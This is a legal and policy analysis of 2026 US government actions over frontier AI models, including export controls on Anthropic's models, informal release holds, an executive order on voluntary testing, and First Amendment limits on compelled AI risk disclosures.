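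CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic. This probably required access to Fable 5 while the public had none, but nobody has said whether CAISI also received the weights. CAISI has not published its results. Anthropic reported that the researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

The government had also helped to test Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This voluntary testing didn't protect the company from an order three days after release. Other developers might conclude that such testing is hardly worth the effort, or that they should get an official's written agreement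 before they launch.

On 30 June Anthropic announced four commitments, which build on nearly two years of voluntary testing with the government:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give "designated government partners" expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, so that they can test both before broad release. Anthropic staff will work alongside them.
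- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, and provide its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and supply computing power for the government's own tests.
- It will work with officials and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

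The first commitment promises access to models, and the second covers records and further tests. Anthropic didn't promise to hand over weights or to delay a release until officials approve. It also didn't say how long early access would last or who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify. Either two days or a month would satisfy the wording, but an evaluator would learn much less in two days.

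### A condition, a bargain or a voluntary act

In the published passages of the second letter, Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He also wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). These passages do not make the permission depend on that commitment. A legal testing condition might have said that Anthropic needed no licence as long as CAISI could test its models. The permission did have one clear legal limit, a list of approved organisations, which Lutnick could change "at any time".

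Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models to explain the final withdrawal, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that the new safeguards mattered. He also said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no American statute requires anyone to approve a model.

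DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Commerce lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several steps. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists them as finding and fixing security risks, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government, and calls them "the price of getting back online". The list doesn't expressly include early access for government testers, which Anthropic's own announcement presents partly as a continuation of earlier work and partly as a new proposal.

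On this evidence, the arrangement looks most like a bargain that neither side could enforce in court. If Anthropic broke its promise of early access, it would not violate a licence, because it no longer needed one. But Lutnick could send another letter imposing new licence requirements. He had reserved the right in his second letter to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", and nothing in export law stops him from doing this after a complete withdrawal.

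Anthropic had good reasons to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing only weeks earlier, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that a government able to switch off its models at will could have threatened those plans. Anthropic might also have done some of what it committed to anyway. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But on 12 June, Anthropic complained that this order didn't follow a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute.

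Anthropic kept consulting officials after it no longer needed their permission. On 30 June, when the controls on Mythos 5 had ended, it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for more of its Glasswing partners. A developer that has just lost its main product for more than two weeks is unlikely to test the limits of its legal duties.

Kessler extended the threat to other companies. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to companies that didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing models under the president's June executive order. Export controls could therefore pressure companies to take part in testing that is formally voluntary. This pressure is strongest on developers with many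 foreign customers, and it depends on companies believing that BIS would win in court or that waiting for a ruling would be too damaging.

### The lawsuit by Legion LegalTech

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June, before any court had ruled on such a control, it sued the government in the federal district court in Washington to have the order cancelled. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency economic powers statute, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company would also seek an injunction against enforcement while the case was pending.

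Legion would have faced a difficult question about whether the letter or Anthropic had caused its losses, because the letter restricted only foreign persons and Anthropic decided to disable the models for Americans too. Legion could have answered that Anthropic had no practical alternative and that the letter covered Legion's Canadian employees in any case.

The court never reached these questions because Legion dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available again. An 18-day order can do a lot of damage to a business and end before a judge rules on it. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

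### How far courts can review an export order

Even a longer order would be hard to challenge, because most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that cross-border trade was a foreign-affairs matter largely outside the APA. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), a former official said this was unlikely to have much immediate effect on export rules, which already had their own exemption.

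The federal appeals court for the western states read the exemption very broadly in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a 2021 case about computer files for 3D-printed guns. Several states objected when the government moved the files to Commerce's less strict controls. The court held that Congress had made Commerce's decisions under the Act "in effect, judicially unreviewable". It reasoned that people can sue the federal government only with its consent, and that the consent in the APA doesn't cover these decisions.

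The appeals court in Washington, D.C. leaves a little more room for challenges. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company sued after Commerce restricted American exports to it over human-rights abuses in Xinjiang. The court considered the company's claim that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers, but set a demanding test. A challenger must show that Congress did not expressly rule out review, that no other procedure for review exists, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. The company failed because it could find no such prohibition. FedEx made a similar claim in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), over rules that could penalise it for carrying packages without knowing that their contents needed a licence. It lost, and lost again on appeal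 in 2022.

This test could change the outcome of the dispute over queries. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge who thought that remote use isn't an export could adopt that reading of the statute. Under *Changji Esquel*, the same judge might have to uphold the order, because the 2018 Act doesn't clearly forbid BIS from treating a query as an export. Courts also tend to defer to the executive in foreign affairs, which could further help the government.

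Anthropic has a better argument about the process for identifying emerging technologies, because Congress required that specific step. If Commerce skipped it, Anthropic could argue that section 4817 gave Lutnick no power over these models. The government would then rely on the military-intelligence regulation, which doesn't depend on that process but fits a worldwide ban poorly.

Constitutional claims don't depend on the APA. Anthropic could have argued that it had no fair chance to respond before the order took effect, or that the government was punishing it for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Hegseth didn't issue the order, and Commerce could point to Amazon's report as an independent reason for it.

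A company could also ignore the letter and defend itself if prosecuted. Prosecutors would then have to convince a court that an export had taken place, which the company could dispute despite the limits on suing an agency. But few executives would take this route, because they could go to prison if they had misread the regulations.

### Oversight by Congress

With the courts so limited, much of the scrutiny came from Congress. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, led by Representative Sam Liccardo, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations and red-teaming reports behind the order, the names of the organisations that prepared them, and the results of any tests on other developers' models. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the required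 process for emerging technologies and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted.

Answers to these questions would have shown how the government used tests in its decision, but a letter from four members, unlike a subpoena, can't compel a reply. The members asked for a reply by 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the first users of Mythos 5.

Kessler testified in July that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that none had to. The State, Defence and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval. This lets BIS act very quickly, which is useful if a model is about to cause serious harm. It also lets Commerce shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people without first persuading another department that the evidence is good. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's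 senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

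## Government approval of model releases without a licensing statute, June to December 2026

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any plan to license AI releases. That summer, OpenAI nonetheless held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at officials' request and released it widely only after they gave a "green light". No statute required OpenAI to delay the release or wait for approval, and courts have much less to review when a company agrees to a request than when it disobeys an order.

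### Executive Order 14409

Both the May draft and the final text of the executive order ruled out licensing, although Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reported that some officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI". According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he feared the draft would hinder America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without ceremony on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, called the revision a minor win for the industry because it cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30 and changed little else.

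The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model"
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

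The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen might therefore not be covered. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out, the order does not define a covered model, so a developer reading it could not tell whether its next model would be covered.

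The 30 days of government access come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, not before public release. If a developer plans to give a covered model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, government access could start on 30 January, two months before the public launch. The order gives officials no say over either release date. It also doesn't mention model weights, so a developer could take part by letting officials query the model on the developer's own servers.

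Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials can interpret the order, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so Commerce could use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching section 3(c). A developer can't sue to enforce the disclaimer either, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

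The Congressional Research Service said a dangerous model could go undetected, for example if a major developer declined to take part or a review was too short to find the problem. It also warned that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would attract attackers.

### The GPT-5.6 hold

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the export order. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities, and at the government's request it limited the first release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.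 On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The hold lasted 12 days, well under the 30 in the executive order. But agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so officials made their request before it existed. They also asked for the public launch to be postponed, which the order doesn't provide for, although it does provide for early access and a joint choice of partners. Neither side has published what officials tested during the hold or what would have led them to refuse.

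In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the official also said cooperation was voluntary and companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

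### The unpublished framework

An official told CBS News that the administration had finished the framework in early August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the administration did not publish it. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarised what three people had told Axios about its contents. By their account, the framework covers only closed models. Developers place a new model in a secure environment where cleared officials can examine it, and for 30 days their own employees can make only limited use of it. Both the tests and the framework are classified.

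The limit on employees' use of new models could hurt a developer more than the delay in sales, because developers use their newest models to write software and do research. As in export law, the exemption for open models lets a developer avoid the review by publishing a model's weights.

By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that only big companies had read the rules and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company building its first frontier model would have to guess what the government expected. The administration had still not released the text by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (2026), by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, listed what outsiders didn't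 know about it. One question was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose some of its pre-launch access to American models.

### The White House accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. AP reported that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The safeguards are to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended behaviour by models, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

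Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. A company that ignores it risks mainly embarrassment, though it might also face an FTC case if it falsely advertised an outside audit under the accord. The FTC's 2019 Facebook order also relied on an outside assessor, but the FTC had to approve the assessor and could seek penalties if Facebook broke the terms.

On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to make recommendations. Its charter proposes studying whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic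 for the Pentagon.

At its first meeting, the group agreed on a "protocol and path" for implementing the accord, Clayton said in an interview (quoted in RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). The group warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The next day, Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be the "cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

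By its 12 November meeting, the group had moved from threats to incentives. Shorouk News reported that the group urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, to encourage developers to report serious ones. Officials also discussed pre-release testing, which remained voluntary.

Bills to require testing were still pending in late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the rules for frontier developers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants the NSA to review models, argued on 17 November that private testers could help but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, MeriTalk reported. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues.

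### Whether this amounts to licensing

In an August article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argued that the administration was already running a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only. The president, he wrote, now set the standards for new models and decided who got them early and when the public could have them. No single step amounted to a licence, but every developer had seen from the export order what might happen if it refused. Conner's greatest fear was that officials would grant favours in secret. For example, they could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee without anyone outside knowing.

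Conner accepted that the government could stop a model in some cases, and thought the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. He wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum objected for different reasons. A lawyer at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that the government was making a "power grab" over an expressive technology. An article in The Blaze, a conservative outlet, raised the concern that a 30-day pause would give China time to catch up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that America could lose its lead if there was too much bureaucracy, according to Reporter.gr.

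The administration's answer is legally accurate, since OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any rule. But a developer considering that choice would remember that Anthropic had declined to pause Fable 5 and received an export order three days after launch. In some respects OpenAI was worse off than an applicant for a real licence, who usually knows the criteria, gets a deadline and can appeal against a refusal.

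"Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. It is harder to say whether the administration runs a general licensing system, because the public evidence is mainly that one launch, Anthropic's experience and anonymous accounts of a document that few people have read.

### The emergency economic powers statute

If a developer refused a request, the government would need a statute to compel it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* favoured five powers, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate transactions "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise" and require reports about them. In 2023 President Biden relied partly on the Act when he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies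 to report foreign customers training large models.

But the Act covers only transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A Chinese company that rents American computers to train a model clearly has such an interest, but it is hard to find one when an American developer sells access to its model to a hospital in Ohio. The government could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, since courts have read "any interest" broadly, but that theory would let a president require licenses for almost any large American company's products.

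Congress also barred the president from using the Act to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly and in any format. When Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in 2020, courts in Washington and Philadelphia blocked his restrictions, partly because the restrictions would have stopped Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad. A chatbot's answers are arguably information too. The government would have a better case for controlling weights, which mainly instruct a computer, or for using an exception for certain materials already under export controls, though using the exception would again raise the question of what export law covers.

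In February 2026, the Supreme Court limited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. The Court held, six to three, that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected exceptions to it for emergencies or foreign affairs.

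The ruling doesn't settle the question for AI. The Act mentions licences but not tariffs, so a president could still try to require a licence for a developer's sales to foreign customers and make testing a condition of the licence. Requiring approval for every new model before Americans can use it would be much more like the tariffs, because the president would again be basing a vast domestic power on general words about foreign commerce.

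### Section 606(c) of the Communications Act

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations, or have the government use them, after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The government must compensate the owners. President Roosevelt used section 606 after Pearl Harbor to put radio under wartime control. The section also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation at a wide range of frequencies, but only if they are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computer chips emit a little radiation, but a server is unlikely to meet the navigational condition.

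Section 606(d) might serve the government better because it covers facilities for wire communication, which perhaps include some of the network equipment in a data centre. The government can use this power only during an actual or threatened war. Closing a data centre to stop one model would also cut off every hospital and bank that used it, and the developer could still run its copy of the model elsewhere. Neither provision mentions software or testing, and taking over a transmitter would not show officials what a model can do.

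### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 comes closest to controlling the information a model contains. It protects "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified them. Information can be Restricted Data as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person never saw a government document. By that logic, a model could produce Restricted Data by working out an undisclosed weapon design from published physics. Disclosing such data is a crime if the person intends the disclosure to harm the United States or help another country, or has reason to believe it will. The attorney general can also ask a judge to block the disclosure.

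The government obtained such an order in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had pieced the information together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the law was constitutional.

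If officials found that an unreleased model could explain an undisclosed weapon design, they might obtain a similar order against releasing it. They would first need evidence, and the Act doesn't require a developer to let them look for it. Many developers would cooperate anyway, because only people with the right clearance can tell whether an answer contains Restricted Data. A judge might allow the release with a filter that blocks nuclear answers, if the filter worked. The Act gives officials no power over a model that is dangerous only for other reasons, such as its ability to hack a bank or help someone grow a virus.

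Ball and Frazier suggest using the Homeland Security Act instead, which would avoid compulsion. If CAISI's voluntary tests revealed a serious cyber threat, the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, could declare that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. The declaration would make money available from a response fund to help hospitals and local governments find and fix weaknesses, but it would not delay the model's release.

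### When a request becomes a threat

Officials may ask a company to act and argue strongly for it, but under the First Amendment they may not threaten it with punishment to suppress speech they couldn't lawfully ban. The main precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer would then visit the distributor to ask what it had done. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but one distributor withdrew the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful censorship, because people don't lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats".

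In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court applied this rule to a regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA's case continue. To decide whether an official coerced a company, courts commonly consider her words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company understood her to be threatening it, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. Damages can still be hard to get. In 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough in 2018, when she allegedly made the offer.

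Under this test, OpenAI could argue that Commerce had just shut down a competitor's models and had the power to do the same to GPT-5.6. Altman's phrase "bad news" suggests that the company didn't welcome the request. The officials' own words might matter most, but neither side has published them.

OpenAI would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. Officials who ask for a delay because a model is good at hacking are responding to a danger rather than an opinion, so it is far from clear that *Bantam Books* applies. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if officials had held the model back until it changed its answers about the president. Conner finds it easy to imagine secret demands of this kind, given the administration's rules against "woke AI", but he cites no example.

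### After the company agrees

A developer that believes officials have exceeded their powers, rather than suppressed its speech, would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. It would need to challenge a final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. A phone call asking for a delay formally has no such consequences. Even the NSA's decision that a model is "covered" may not qualify, because the order attaches no duty to that decision. The government would argue that the company's compliance was voluntary.

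A short restriction is also hard to challenge in court. GPT-5.6 was on limited release for 12 days, and judges usually dismiss disputes that have already ended. They make an exception for disputes that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to happen again to the same company. OpenAI's references to a "repeatable process" might help it qualify for this exception, but it would have to be willing to sue the officials whose goodwill it needs for its next launch.

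Customers might be more willing than the developer to sue. In *Bantam Books*, the distributor gave in to the government and the publishers sued. But the publishers had lost sales of their own books, while a customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would need to identify a right of its own and prove that the government caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, and the Supreme Court dismissed their case partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them. OpenAI's public statement that it acted "at their request" would help a customer, though the company could add that it already limited access to its cybersecurity model.

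A developer could test whether the government's request is binding by releasing the model anyway. If the government did nothing, that would show the request was voluntary. If Commerce responded with another export letter, the developer would then have a written order to challenge, but Congress has largely exempted orders under the export-control statute from ordinary judicial review.

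## First Amendment challenges to compelled assessments and disclosures

A developer that can't get an export order or an informal hold reviewed under administrative law can still challenge it as unconstitutional, most likely under the First Amendment. The amendment stops the government from silencing people and companies or forcing them to speak. An agency compels speech when it demands a report on a model's dangers, and it may suppress speech when it blocks a release, but only if a model or its answers count as speech.

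### How closely courts examine compelled speech

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that judges choose between. By default, a law that dictates what someone must say faces strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails. A law regulating commercial speech, such as advertising, faces intermediate scrutiny and must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

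The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this because he had little constitutional interest in leaving out a fact about his own services.

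The Court narrowed this rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, most of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused, five votes to four, to apply *Zauderer*, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority added that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

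Lower courts have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. But as Sokhansanj and Arnold point out, courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a compulsory label warning of one would probably fail the lenient test.

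### Reports that made companies judge

In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that the government could not force companies to state, in a filing and on their websites, that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". Congress wanted companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the statement was required of any company that couldn't rule this out. By two votes to one, the judges held that the lenient test covered advertising and product labels but not this statement. They also thought the phrase made a company accept moral responsibility for a war, which it might dispute. Companies no longer had to pass this judgment on their own products, but they still had to investigate their suppliers and file the rest of the report.

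The closest precedent for an AI risk assessment is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required online businesses to write a report before launching a service that children were likely to use. The report had to assess whether the service could expose children to harmful content and include a plan to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The reports were not commercial speech because businesses had to give an opinion on a contested question. The requirement failed strict scrutiny because California could have pursued its aim in other ways, such as by encouraging voluntary content filters.

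California had argued that the reports were confidential, since only the attorney general could demand them. The court said confidentiality did not remove the First Amendment problem, because businesses still had to create the reports. It cited a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that charities give their donor lists to the same office, even though the office was supposed to keep the lists secret.

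In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California social media law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* quotes the main provision, which required platforms to tell the state how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to supply statistics on the posts they had flagged in each category. The lower court had treated these disclosures as facts about a product. The appeals judges thought the state's categories forced companies to take positions on heated political issues, though they suggested that a law could require platforms to disclose their existing policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed sections.

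A government lawyer could distinguish both California cases from AI testing. In those cases, companies had to judge what other people said online, which made the reports a step towards censorship. Whether a model can write working attack code is a question about a product, and engineers can answer it by experiment. This distinction is fairly convincing for test results, but less so for a company's view of how much risk society should accept.

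### Oregon's drug prices and California's climate reports

The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to accept duties to report facts. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, a 2025 opinion by Judge Koh, the court upheld a 2018 Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report information about their prices to the state. It treated the reports as commercial speech and found that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. It also rejected the manufacturers' claim that Oregon was taking their property.

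On 9 November 2026, the same court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's estimate that one law covers about 1,971 companies and the other about 2,675. The judges distinguished between the reports based on what each company had to say.

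| Report | What the company must state | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 253, Scopes 1 and 2 | Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Intermediate | Valid |
| SB 253, Scope 3 | Emissions of its suppliers, customers and other outsiders | Strict | Invalid |
| SB 261 | The financial risks that climate change poses to it, and its response | Strict | Invalid |

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court treated a company's own past emissions as facts that investors can use. A climate-risk report, by contrast, requires predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage, as well as value judgements about how the company should respond, within a framework set by the state. The Scope 3 requirement failed because other businesses hold the data, so a company would often have to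 rely on industry averages. The court thought California could make its own estimates instead.

An AI developer's test results resemble the first row of the table, an estimate of the harm that customers or thieves might do with the model resembles the second, and a forecast of catastrophe resembles the third. These are only analogies, and the ruling is preliminary. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked all of SB 253. He did not think emissions data became commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) suggests that this disagreement could lead to review by the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court.

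### xAI and the ingredients of Grok

The first federal ruling on an AI transparency law came in a case brought by xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The company sued on 29 December 2025 to block California's AB 2013, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. The law requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer in California. The summary must cover the data's general sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted work, personal information or synthetic data.

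xAI argued that the law dictated the content of its speech and so required strict scrutiny. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. The passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) shows why he considered the summaries commercial speech: they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. He rejected xAI's claim that the law was really meant to root out bias, since nothing in its text mentions bias. He also rejected, for the time being, the argument that the law destroyed xAI's trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* says the company had not identified those secrets precisely enough.

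The ruling was only a partial win for California. Bernal was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test because the case had little to do with misleading advertising. He thought it too early to say whether the law required more disclosure than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

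xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label and emphasise that it reveals neither source code nor weights. Rashkovich works for a group that filed a brief supporting the law. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November, and the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, citing the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

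Lawyers quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws. The most relevant are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and information about risk. Anthropic and OpenAI are working to comply with AB 2013, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), so not every developer shares xAI's objection.

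### Four demands on one developer

Suppose a developer in San Francisco asks its new model 200 questions about growing a dangerous virus, and the developer's biologists judge that 31 of the answers would help an attacker. An agency with statutory authority then makes four demands of the developer.

A demand for existing logs, filed in confidence, is the easiest to defend. The developer has already written everything in the logs, so the agency isn't making it say anything new, and no customer will see them. Governments routinely collect facts this way. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected a lawyer's First Amendment objection to naming clients on a tax form about large cash payments. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit required an investment manager to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the Commission would be the only audience. The biologists' ratings in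 the logs are opinions, but the agency would be collecting them as evidence, much as it might subpoena an internal memo.

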